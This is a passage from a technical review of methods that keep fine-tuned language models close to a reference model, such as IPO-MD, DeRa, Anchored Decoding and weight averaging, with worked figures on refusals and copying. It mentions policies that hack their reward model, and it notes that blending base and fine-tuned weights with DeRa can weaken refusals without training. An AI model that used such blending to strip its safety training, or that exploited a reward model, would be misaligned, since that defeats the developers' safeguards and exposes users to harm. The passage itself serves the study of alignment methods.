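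Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used alternative, replaces the square with −log σ(τ × gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so if a pair always gets the same label, DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart. IPO instead pulls them back once the gap passes 1/(2τ).

Offline IPO trains on a fixed dataset, while online IPO draws both responses from π and labels them with a preference model. Calandriello and colleagues proved that online IPO's average update points in the same direction as that of self-play in the KL-regularised preference game, and that its loss is stationary only at the game's equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later proved that, with high probability, the final policy of online IPO converges.

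### Sampling both responses from the mixture

IPO-MD keeps the loss and draws both responses from the mixture m. Setting β = 0 gives online IPO, and at β = 1 all the responses come from the reference. Like Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD comes to rest at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ).

To see why the two methods share this resting point, consider the factor that scales the average update for a response y:

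P(y ≻ m) − 1/2 − τ · (log(π(y)/μ(y)) − the average of this log-ratio over m).

At the resting point, this factor is zero for every response. It therefore makes no difference whether the responses being updated come from π, as in Nash-MD-PG, or from m. (The paper's formula leaves out the average at the end, which is harmless only at β = 0. The resting point is correct either way.)

The mixture at this point is the equilibrium for the stronger penalty τ/(1−β), but the deployed policy π is subject only to the penalty τ. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, where people prefer A 70% of the time, τ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the mixture gives A 57.4% of the time. The trained policy gives A 59.9% of the time, the same as after online IPO.

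How close π stays to μ depends mainly on τ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at the resting point a response is at most e^(1/τ) times as likely under π as under μ. This limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and 485 million at τ = 0.05, and it does not depend on β.

The sampler does change what the policy learns from during training. In the earlier example, the reference refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and the policy π refuses it one time in a million. A million responses from π will contain about one refusal, while a million from the mixture will contain about 10 at β = 0.125 and 100 at β = 0.25. IPO-MD can learn from these refusals directly because it updates on both responses in every pair.

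A pair that contains a refusal also has a strong effect. Training has lowered the log-odds of refusing by about 18.4, but at τ = 0.05 the IPO loss allows a shift of at most 10 in either direction. The update therefore makes refusing more likely even if the preference model picks the dangerous answer.

### The summarisation test

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods by training a small, 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels. They tuned each method, trying β = 0.125 and 0.25 for those that use β, then retrained it with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, they used PaLM 2 to compare every run of one with every run of the other on 2,000 prompts.

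| | Win rate against Nash-MD-PG | Against online DPO | Against a policy trained on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 62.1% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.8% | 60.0% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5% of direct comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the two were indistinguishable. IPO-MD's lead over Nash-MD-PG can't be credited to the mixture, because online IPO did just as well without one.

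The comparison isn't clean evidence for the IPO loss either. After tuning, IPO-MD used τ = 1, while Nash-MD-PG used τ = 0.008 and a learning rate less than a third as high. Such different penalties lead the methods toward different policies. IPO's updates may also have been less noisy because they use both responses. The paper proves that this reduces noise under a condition on the policy and the preference model.

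Weak evidence suggests that mixing helps when the other settings are poor. In a separate sweep with the lower learning rate and fewer training steps, a non-zero β usually improved IPO-MD's win rate. But the best setting overall was β = 0.125, the smaller of the two values tried, and a well-tuned run with no mixture matched it. The comparisons measured only the quality of summaries, so they don't show whether the mixture preserved any safe behaviour.

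### Pairing a mixture with its opposite

Later methods draw the two responses in a pair from different distributions. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) drew some pairs from the current policy alone. For the other pairs, they drew one response from the mixture at β = 0.5 and the other from an extrapolation away from the reference, at β = −0.5. In a simplified setting with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, they proved that a sampler of this kind makes DPO converge much faster than uniform sampling does.

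They then trained language models on prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset. After three rounds, the policy trained with the mixed sampler beat the reference on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% when both responses came from the current policy. On a second, general set of prompts, the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference within the variation between seeds. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the winners, so a policy that exploited its errors would have scored well, even on safety prompts.

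Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, used a gentler version and tracked KL divergence as well as reward. Half of their pairs came from the current policy. The other half combined a response at β = 0.1 with one at β = −0.1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, with a reward model standing in for human labellers:

| | Reward | KL(π‖μ), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs at every step, current policy only | −4.96 | 21.5 |
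| New pairs at every step, PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 |
| New pairs once per round, current policy only | −10.16 | 35.2 |
| New pairs once per round, PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |

PILAF reached a slightly higher reward with nearly 30% less divergence, but required 1.5 times as much sampling. When training began from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset, PILAF also ended with a higher reward and much lower divergence than sampling from that policy alone, which made divergence rise quickly while the reward gains faded.

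This is not a success for near-reference data, though, because for every response that PILAF moves towards the reference, it moves the paired response away.

The contrast between the two may matter more than closeness to μ. Even the lower divergence, 15.4 nats, exceeds the 13.8 nats that can make a one-in-a-million event certain.

### The mixture as the reference inside the loss

A developer can put the mixture into a DPO or IPO loss in place of μ without sampling from it. Each frozen model scores the two finished responses, and the software averages the scores with weights 1−β and β. Because the normaliser Z cancels in these losses, this gives the exact mixture of whole responses.

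Alami and colleagues used this in α-SPIN, a modification of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). Each round of SPIN uses the DPO loss to train the model to prefer a human-written answer to one from an earlier version of the model. The loss normally takes the previous round's policy as its reference, so after the first round it no longer involves the base model. α-SPIN adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, which, as explained earlier, amounts to using a geometric mixture of the previous policy and the base as the reference.

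The reported results for Gemma-2B use a weight of only 0.05 on the base model. With weights above 0.2, the policy stayed so close to the base that its benchmark scores hardly rose from round to round. At 0.05, the average over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 46.65 to 47.60 between the first and third rounds when the losing answers came from the two previous policies, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 when they came from the latest policy alone. Both versions used the mixed reference, so these figures compare only the sources of losing answers. The evidence for the mixed reference itself is a set of conversation scores in which α-SPIN seemed to beat SPIN, particularly on humanities and science questions.

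A weight of 0.05 also has little effect over only three rounds. If each round applied the same reward, the total shift in log-odds away from the base would be about 95% of what it would be with no base model in the reference. It remains an open question whether a small weight would limit drift enough over many more rounds.

*RainbowPO* (2024) also mixes two references in a DPO-type loss. The starting model may be too conservative a reference, so the mixture is meant to soften it without discarding its preferences altogether.

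### The mixture as a target to imitate

IPO-MD draws the responses it compares from the mixture, but the trained policy need not resemble the mixture. Imitation instead trains the deployed model to match it. If this succeeds, the developer gets roughly the policy that a stronger penalty would have produced, and needs to run only one model afterwards.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, call this training-time realignment. Their reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and their second model was DeepScaleR, a version of the reference that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and less wordy. At each token, they combined the two models' logits into a target distribution, and they trained a copy of the reference to reduce its KL divergence from that target. This took 200 steps on mathematics problems, whereas training DeepScaleR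 had taken 3,800 GPU-hours.

| Model | β | Tokens saved | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | – | 30.0% | 80.2% |
| Imitates the mixture | 0.5 | 17.4% | 38.3% | 83.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 0 | 33.9% | 37.5% | 85.2% |
| Imitates an extrapolation | −0.5 | 37.5% | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Imitates an extrapolation | −1 | 42.1% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| The same, applied twice | −1 | 54.6% | 29.2% | 81.4% |
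| The same, applied three times | −1 | 60.5% | 14.6% | 75.9% |

The paper's headline 54.6% saving in length comes from extrapolating away from the reference twice. In theory, the second application moves the target to β = −3. Accuracy at that point is about level with the reference on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and well below DeepScaleR's. The true mixture saved 17.4%, about half as much as DeepScaleR, while keeping most of DeepScaleR's gains in accuracy. This is what one would hope for from an equal blend, but the experiment did not test whether imitating a mixture restores refusals or other safe behaviour. The student was trained only on mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to match the target elsewhere.

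### What near-reference data leave out

Sampling close to the reference reduces coverage, and the policy learns little about responses that seldom appear in its training data, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the policy gives an answer 1% of the time that the reference gives one time in a million. At β = 0.25, the mixture gives it about 0.1% of the time, so the preference model scores it a tenth as often. If the answer exploits an error in the preference model, this slows reward hacking. If the answer is better than any the reference would find, mixing slows its discovery by the same factor. If the answer is harmful and the preference model would have given it a low score, the correction also arrives more slowly.

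Mixing offers no such brake at the very start, when π is a copy of μ and the mixture is identical to both.

Another weakness of pairwise losses is that they constrain only the responses that appear in pairs. Suppose μ gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C one time in a million, and people like A and B equally. A policy that gives A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90% keeps the same odds between A and B. The IPO loss is therefore as low as possible on every pair of A and B, and only a pair that compares C with A or B can reveal the problem.

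| Source of both responses | How often it gives C | Pairs that set C against A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90% | 18% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 55% | 50% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 14% | 24% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Reference | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

A little mixing helps here because the policy has nearly settled on C, so most of its pairs compare C with itself and provide no training signal. Mixing in some of the reference brings A and B back into the comparisons. With β = 0.5, however, C almost disappears from the data while the policy keeps producing it. Calandriello and colleagues raise the same concern about fixed datasets.

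The second drawback is that the training samples don't reflect how the model itself behaves. In the earlier example where π gives a bad answer half the time, the mixture at β = 0.25 gives it 3.1% of the time. A developer who audits the training samples could therefore badly underestimate how often the deployed model will misbehave. Sampling separately from π for auditing solves this and takes little compute compared with training.

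Some algorithms also handle mismatched data better than others. Policy-gradient methods assume that the current policy generated the responses they train on, and they need importance weights if it did not. DPO and IPO can learn from pairs of responses that another model generated.

### Tests that measure safety

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest recent test, AdvGame, which trains two language models together. An attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests to disguise which is which, and a defender learns to deflect the harmful ones and help with the rest. One version uses the loss and sampling scheme from IPO-MD, and another combines the same sampling with DPO.

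With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the defender, AdvGame made attacks noticeably less successful while preserving or improving the model's usefulness. Paulus and colleagues also report that their sampling scheme made training much more stable than sampling from the current policy alone. But this stability doesn't show that the sampling made the defender safer, because AdvGame also differs from earlier methods in its judges, rewards and separate attacker.

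AdvGame approximated the geometric mixture with a moving average of the trained model's own weights, instead of sampling from a mixture with a fixed reference. At every step, the average moves a fraction γ of the way towards the current weights, so the starting model's share shrinks. With γ = 0.01, for example, that share would be about 0.004% after 1,000 steps. The defender's samples therefore came from a slightly older version of itself, and the KL penalty in the loss tied it to the original model.

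No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of true mixture sampling on harmful outputs. Such a test would change only β, keep the loss, τ and the reference fixed, and count harmful responses from both the deployed policy and the mixture.

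## Anchoring at generation time

Nash-MD and IPO-MD use a geometric mixture during training, but users still get the current policy π. Developers can instead give users the mixture by running π and the reference μ together whenever they generate text. They can also generate a training dataset this way, which requires the extra computation only once and lets them discard bad responses before training. When serving live users, they have to run both models for every response and rarely have time to check it.

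Some methods fix the mixing weight β, so the blend's distance from μ varies from token to token. Others limit the distance and let β vary.

### Fixing the weight

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a fixed weight. The best strength τ for a KL penalty is not known before training, so developers usually train a separate model at each of several strengths and compare them. With DeRa, they can train one model and try other strengths by changing β, because mixing has the same effect as a stronger penalty, at least in theory.

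DeRa generates text from the token-level mixture by averaging the two models' logits at every step. Running both models takes twice the time and memory of running π alone, because they are the same size. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a promising strength, then training one new model at that strength and deploying only that model.

### Comparing blends with retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on a toy problem with a known reward. A small T5 model summarised news articles and lost a point whenever a summary's length fell outside the range of 40 to 50. DeRa's blends and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. In both cases the summaries got worse as the reward rose, because the reward ignored their content. A tool for choosing τ should reproduce the effects of retraining, and DeRa reproduced even the reward hacking.

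Their next test used Reddit summaries and a larger T5 model trained with a penalty of τ = 0.1. Blends approximated models retrained with penalties from 0.01 to 0.2, and PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The blends' win rates closely followed those of the retrained models, and both showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would have been better. When the team trained the policy with DPO instead, the blends correctly indicated that a stronger penalty would be better. The blends matched the retrained models less well on how often a model gave the higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred, and the gap grew as β became more negative.

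The evidence on hallucination is more limited, because Liu and colleagues give sample texts but no hallucination rates. A PaLM 2 model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. At β = 0.989, which is almost the pure reference policy, its answer about student debt included a point about low-income borrowers that was not on the list. At β = −1 the answer kept to the list, and at β = −4 it copied the list word for word and added stray characters.

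For dialogue, they used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. GPT-4 scored blends from β = 1 to β = −1 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions marked out of 10. The score at β = 0.5 was still close to the best, so they retrained Zephyr at the equivalent penalty, τ = 0.2:

| | MT-Bench | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| Original policy, τ = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |
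| Retrained policy, τ = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |

The original training had reduced Zephyr's accuracy in mathematics by about two thirds. Retraining with double the penalty recovered nearly three quarters of that loss and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both results come from the retrained model, so they show that DeRa found a good penalty, but not that the blend itself would score as well. These models are also old and small by current standards.

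### When the reference is the less safe model

The same pair of Zephyr models produced the earlier fake-credit-card example, in which the trained policy refused and the reference gave instructions. At β = 5/6, the response disavowed criminal activity but then gave a general overview, so moving towards the reference had undone part of the safety training.

For this pair, more weight on the reference restores lost mathematical ability but also removes refusals. Both are differences between the two models, and the formula does not distinguish damage from improvement. A developer therefore has to check which model is safer for each behaviour that matters, and may find that no single β suits all of them.

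Liu and colleagues present DeRa as a way to tailor a model to individual users, and note that the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B publish both base and fine-tuned versions. Anyone with both sets of weights can also use DeRa to weaken a model's refusals without any training.

### The same blend for images

Diffusion models make an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, adapted DeRa to these models. At each step, a diffusion model gives a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, for the slightly cleaner version that comes next. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function, and a weighted average of two quadratics is another quadratic, so the geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also Gaussian. If both models use the same variance, the mixture keeps that variance and its mean is

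(1−β) · (mean under π) + β · (mean under μ).

Each step therefore has a simple, exact formula. But blending step by step only approximates a blend over finished images, much as token-level mixing only approximates a blend over complete texts.

The team trained SDXL, an image generator, at six penalty strengths from 500 to 10,000. They then tested whether blending a weakly penalised model with the original SDXL could match a more strongly penalised one. On three automatic measures of image quality, the average error was below 0.5% of the mean score.

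That figure overstates the result because the six models had very similar scores. On PickScore, a model of human preferences, they ranged only from 0.2273 to 0.2314. On two of the three measures, blending from the model trained at τ = 2,000 was about as accurate as assuming that stronger penalties would leave its score unchanged.

Starting from the model trained at τ = 500 is a harder test, because that model had hacked its reward and scored at least 0.0035 below all the others on PickScore. Every blend scored within 0.0011 of the matching retrained model, so blending made up at least two thirds of the difference. In the published examples, a β of 0.75 also restored the detail and style of images from the model trained at τ = 2,000. Here the reference was the better model to move towards. But Manujith and colleagues warn that a blend can match a retrained model's scores and still produce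 images that look different.

Training SDXL at one penalty strength took about 336 GPU-hours, so trying ten strengths with a single trained model takes 90% fewer training GPU-hours than training a model for each. Generating each image then requires the computation of running two models.

### Fixing the distance

A fixed weight applies the same correction to a harmless choice of words as to a token that continues a memorised page. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, adjusts the weight at every token to stay within a limit on KL divergence. It is meant to stop language models from reciting copyrighted text. The risky model, π, is a large model whose training data may include copyrighted books. The safe model, μ, was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Unlike most references in this field, μ is not an earlier version of π.

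At each token, the decoder chooses the next-token distribution p that minimises KL(p‖π) while keeping KL(p‖μ) within a limit of k nats. If π already meets the limit, the decoder uses π unchanged. Otherwise, it minimises KL(p‖π) plus a multiple of KL(p‖μ), and the solution is a geometric mixture of π and μ. A quick numerical search finds the smallest β that meets the limit.

Suppose the next token of a memorised passage has a probability of 99% under π and 1% under μ, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative:

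| Budget for this token, in nats | β | Chance of the memorised token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 4.51 or more | 0 | 99% |

Even a budget as large as 1.5 nats per token makes copying a passage very unlikely, because copying takes many tokens. On its own, π would reproduce 20 such tokens in a row 82% of the time, but with this budget the chance falls to about one in three million.

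A refusal may depend on a single token, so the protection doesn't build up in the same way, but a fixed budget can still preserve refusals much better than a fixed weight. In the earlier example, μ refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and π refuses one time in a million. A mixture at β = 0.25 refuses about 0.01% of the time. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, and that token has a budget of 0.5 nats, the decoder raises β to about 0.82 and refuses 78% of the time. With a budget of 1.5 nats, it refuses 53% of the time.

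He and colleagues let the decoder save unused budget for later tokens. Tokens on which the models' predictions agree use very little. Because copying usually began early in a continuation, the decoder also starts a response in debt if the risky model π gives parts of the prompt much higher probability than the safe model μ does. The debt is the average of the five largest log-ratios, log(π/μ), among the prompt tokens. With a debt of 6 nats and an allowance of 1.5 nats per token, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone.

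In tests, saving unspent budget worked better than a fixed cap or a single lump sum, and removing the debt made results worse. Blending also beat a simpler rule that used π when the models were close enough and μ otherwise. But saving is risky when a harm depends on a single token. Ten tokens on which the models agree, at 1.5 nats each, save 15 nats, which is more than enough to make a one-in-a-million token certain.

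### A guarantee for the whole response

The rules for each token together guarantee near access-freeness, a property that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. Its definition compares a model with a safe model, which had no access to a given copyrighted work during training. A model is K-near access-free if, for every prompt, the divergence of its responses from the safe model's is at most K. The original definition allows a different safe model for each work and more than one measure of divergence. Anchored Decoding uses the same safe model for every work and, in its main version, KL divergence.

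The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. For a decoder p, the divergence KL(p‖μ) over whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that p generates. If the token budgets add up to at most K, the total divergence is also at most K. This bound still holds when the decoder saves unused budget for later tokens, because it subtracts what it has already used before setting the next limit.

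This guarantee still holds when a response is generated token by token, unlike the earlier bound on bad events for a geometric mixture. That bound depended on a normaliser for whole responses, but KL divergence can be limited one token at a time. Limiting it this way loses some quality. The decoder uses up the allowed divergence without knowing what comes later, so another distribution over whole responses may meet the same limit and stay closer to π.

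### Copying, fluency and facts

He et al. tested two safe models, the 7-billion-parameter Comma and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter version they trained themselves. They paired each with three risky models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout). Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 shared a vocabulary, so the other five pairs generated text one byte at a time.

They prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured overlap with the real text in six ways. The copying gap is the difference between the risky and safe models on these measures. He and colleagues report closing up to 75% of the gap with fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. They treated 75% as the threshold for high protection and gave each method's best scores among the settings that reached it:

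| Safe model | Risky model | Supported claims, safe model alone | Supported claims, anchored | Fluency (1–5), safe model alone | Fluency, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma | Llama 3.1 | 9% | 53% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Comma | Llama 3.1 | 16% | 52% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| TinyComma | Qwen 2.5 | 9% | 48% | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Comma | Qwen 2.5 | 16% | 49% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| TinyComma | Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 56% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
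| Comma | Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 56% | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The claims came from short biographies, and a language model checked them against web searches. Anchored Decoding had the best score for both facts and fluency in all six pairs. The next-best method on facts, which swaps in the small model's probabilities for common words, reached 44% with the first pair.

The safe models had very little factual knowledge, so most of the facts in the blended text must have come from the risky model. But the method can also suppress facts. It treats large differences between the models' predictions as a sign of memorised text, and obscure facts that only the larger model has learned produce the same differences. As the budget grew, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people and more slowly for little-known ones.

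With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone, a far smaller slowdown than DeRa's doubling. The safe model is so small that it adds less than 3% to the arithmetic. Working in bytes made generation 1.5 times slower and increased the wait for the first byte from 0.14 to 3.6 seconds. Calculating the debt took up most of that wait.

### How much the guarantee promises

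The experiments used allowances of 0.1 to 20 nats per token and responses of up to 200 tokens. For a 200-token response, the total budget was therefore 20 to 4,000 nats before subtracting any debt. Only 13.8 nats are needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. He and colleagues describe 1.5 nats per token as a good setting for high protection, but even that adds up to 300 nats over 200 tokens. The guarantee allows far more copying than they observed, so the low rate is mainly due to the blending at each token.

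Long responses make this worse, since the total grows with length. Keeping the total at 1 nat would leave 0.005 nats per token for a 200-token response and 0.0005 for a 2,000-token one, and the text would be very close to the safe model's own. A developer can get a more useful figure by recording how much of the limit the decoder actually uses in each response. The average over many responses estimates the true divergence, which may be well below the limit.

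The guarantee also limits only an average over responses. He and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits each token's probability to e^k times its probability under the safe model μ. The solution is then no longer a geometric mixture. The decoder scales up π's probabilities and lowers any that exceed the limit to the limit. No response can become more than e^K times as likely as under μ, but even at K = 20 that factor is 485 million.

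In tests, the stricter version wrote more fluently at a given level of protection but got fewer facts right. He and colleagues prefer the average for copyright, because courts have looked at overall similarity rather than at single high-probability tokens. This reasoning wouldn't apply to instructions for a weapon, where one bad response may be enough to cause harm.

The method also depends on the safe model being free of the unwanted content. Openly licensed web pages can quote protected books, and a user can paste a protected passage into the prompt. He and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that near access-freeness does not settle whether a text infringes copyright. They suggest also using the method for privacy and code safety, but all their tests of unwanted content are about copying. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would need a reference model that lacks it,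 since a model that only refuses to share such knowledge may still have it.

### Intervening only when a response looks unsafe

Anchored Decoding intervenes when two models disagree, even if the disagreement is unrelated to harm. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a prediction of harm and needs no reference model. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations estimates a safety value, which is the probability that the response will be safe if π continues from the current point.

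The decoder draws a token from π and accepts it if its safety value is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, up to a set number of times, and if every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest value. As long as the value stays above c, users get ordinary samples from π. Many earlier decoders multiply each token's probability by an exponential of its safety value. The resulting distribution is the KL-penalised optimum for a single token, with π as the reference, but the reweighting changes the probabilities even in harmless text.

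Einbinder and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs. Suppose 90% of π's responses to a prompt are safe, so the odds of an unsafe one start at 1 to 9. These odds change as the text grows. Among responses that end safely, the chance that the odds ever reach nine times their starting level is at most one in nine. A threshold of c = 0.5 corresponds to a ninefold rise, so the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe responses. At c = 0.2 the limit is 2.8%.

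The proof needs the true safety value, and a classifier only estimates it. The team therefore sets c using a separate collection of safe responses, so that the share it disturbs stays below a chosen target. The following results come from three sets of safety prompts:

| Prompts | Harmless responses, no filter | Value filter | Controlled decoding | Target limit on safe responses disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
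| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 65% |

The filter made these gains while changing most of the safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, because the share it changed closely followed the target. However, a response counts as changed even if only one token was redrawn, and across the wider experiments the filtered text stayed closer to the original model's than other methods' text did. Controlled decoding, one of the exponential methods, ran at the mildest setting tried, which may explain part of its lower scores. The same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final responses, so its mistakes could have raised the filter's scores.

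A value filter requires examples of the harm, whereas Anchored Decoding requires a model that avoids it. The filter is also limited to choosing among the tokens that π proposes. If training has reduced the probability of a refusal to one in a million, drawing 20 more candidates will almost never produce a refusal, even if the filter correctly rejects every other candidate.

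## Averaging weights with the reference model

DeRa and Anchored Decoding run two models for every token. If the current policy π and the reference μ share an architecture, a developer can instead average their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the single resulting model. Each weight of the new model is (1−β) times its value in π plus β times its value in μ. When training has changed the weights only slightly, this model behaves much like the token-level geometric mixture.

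### Why averaged weights resemble averaged logits

Let θ₀ be the reference's weights and θ₀ + d the current policy's, so that d is the change training made. The averaged model has weights θ₀ + (1−β)d. Now take one token at one point in a text, and let f be its logit as a function of the weights. For a small change,

f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g contains the rates at which the logit changes with each weight, and H describes how those rates themselves change. Averaging the two models' logits multiplies both of the last two terms by 1−β. Averaging the weights replaces d with (1−β)d, which multiplies the first of them by 1−β but the second by (1−β)². The two methods therefore differ by

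½ β(1−β) · dᵀHd.

If logits were linear in the weights, H would be zero and the averaged model would be exactly the token-level geometric mixture. In a real network, the error grows with the square of the change in the weights. Between β = 0 and β = 1, the error is largest at β = 0.5.

Suppose a logit is the product of two weights, as in a simple two-layer network. Both weights are 1 in μ and 1.2 in π, so the logits are 1 and 1.44, and their average is 1.22. The averaged weights are both 1.1, and their product is 1.21, an error of 0.01. If π's weights were 3 instead, the average logit would be 5, but the averaged weights would both be 2, and their product would be 4. Making the change in weights ten times larger here makes the error a hundred times larger.

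For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions grows with the square of the logit error, and so with the fourth power of the weight change. The gap between token-level and sequence-level mixing grows at the same rate.

### One model to run, but no bound

Averaging the weights of π and the reference model produces a single model that takes no more memory or computation to run than π. *WARM* (2024), which averages the weights of several reward models, points out that running them all as an ensemble would take more of both. The averaged model is also an ordinary language model, so a developer can sample whole responses from it and compute their exact probabilities.

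Averaging weights works only for closely related models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing its output, so two separately trained networks usually store similar features in different positions, and averaging their weights combines unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly keep their units in place.

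Averaging the weights can make a bad answer far more likely than it is under either model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The good one has a logit of 0, and the bad one's logit is the product of two weights. The weights are 3 and −3 in μ, and −3 and 3 in π, so both models give the bad answer a logit of −9 and a probability of about 0.012%. The averaged weights are both zero, so the averaged model gives the bad answer half the time. Averaging the logits instead would keep the probability at about 0.012%.

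Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes weights so drastically, but a milder version of this is still possible. The earlier bounds on bad events rely on multiplying powers of probabilities. Weight averaging only approximates this, so the bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

Song and Zheng give a bound on the averaged model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For an equal average of two models, the loss exceeds the mean of their losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. This bound helps explain why merged models often remain competent. It is little evidence of safety, though, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses hardly affects an average loss.

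Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging using the Zephyr chat model and MT-Bench. Averaging weights was feasible but had a "performance penalty" compared with averaging logits, which they found consistent with earlier work on combining weights. To check how well the approximation holds for their own models, developers can run π, μ and the averaged model over the same text and compare logits. This requires all three models, but only during testing.

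### Averaged opponents in Nash-EMA

Nash-EMA, the opponent that needs less computation in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, relies on this approximation. The paper's formula for the opponent's weights is (1−β)θ_t + βθ₀, a blend of the current and initial weights, but the text describes a moving average of all past weights. At the reported settings of β = 0.999 and 0.9995, the printed formula would keep the opponent almost identical to the initial model. With a moving average, the initial model's share would fall to about 0.005% and 0.7%, respectively, after 10,000 steps.

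The results fit a moving average better. A policy trained only against the initial model won 14.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained policy, while the two Nash-EMA policies won 46.8% and 32.0%. The models with averaged weights did better than these final policies, winning 47.7% and 51.0%, but the best Nash-MD-PG policy won 59.8%.

The paper describes the averaged weights as a reasonable first-order approximation to a mixture of the past policies, with "no guarantee" of matching it. If the opponent was a moving average, it retained almost nothing of the initial model, so these results are weak evidence about averaging with a fixed reference.

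### Moving back between training rounds

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used weight averaging to limit how far each round of training moves a model. A round has three steps:

1. Train two policies separately from the same starting model, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights.
2. Merge the two policies.
3. Average the merged model with the round's starting model, usually at β = 0.7, and start the next round from the result.

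The second step merges the two policies by spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the changes that training made. Those changes were nearly at right angles, so a plain average would have shortened them by about 30% and moved the merged model back towards the starting model. Ramé and colleagues made that move in the third step instead, where they could control it.

Averaging at β = 0.7 keeps 30% of the round's change in weights. For a small change, the reward rises roughly in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The model should therefore keep about 30% of the reward gain but only 9% of the divergence. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaging back towards the starting weights reduced divergence proportionally more than reward. At a given divergence, the averaged models also had higher reward than checkpoints from ordinary training.

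Repeating the process improved results through the third round. In comparisons with Mixtral, another open-weight model, WARP's preference score rose from 0.13 after the first round to 0.18 after the third, then fell to 0.16 and 0.17 in the next two. A model consistently judged "better" would score 1. These results are old, and none of the tests counted harmful outputs.

WARP also anchors each round to a different model, so changes can add up across rounds. If five rounds made equal changes in the same direction, keeping 30% of each would take the model 1.5 times as far from the original as one full round. If the changes were all at right angles to each other, it would end up 0.67 times as far. A developer who wants the model to stay near a trusted model would have to average its weights with the trusted model's, as WARP allows at the end of training.

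### Merging an instruction-tuned model with its base

WARP averaged in the model that reinforcement learning had started from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used an earlier model, merging instruction-tuned models with their pretrained base models. They wanted to repair calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, instruction tuning had raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a similar rise in accuracy.

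They mainly used spherical interpolation, but plain averaging gave similar results in most of their tests. For Gemma-3-12B, with β as the weight on the base model:

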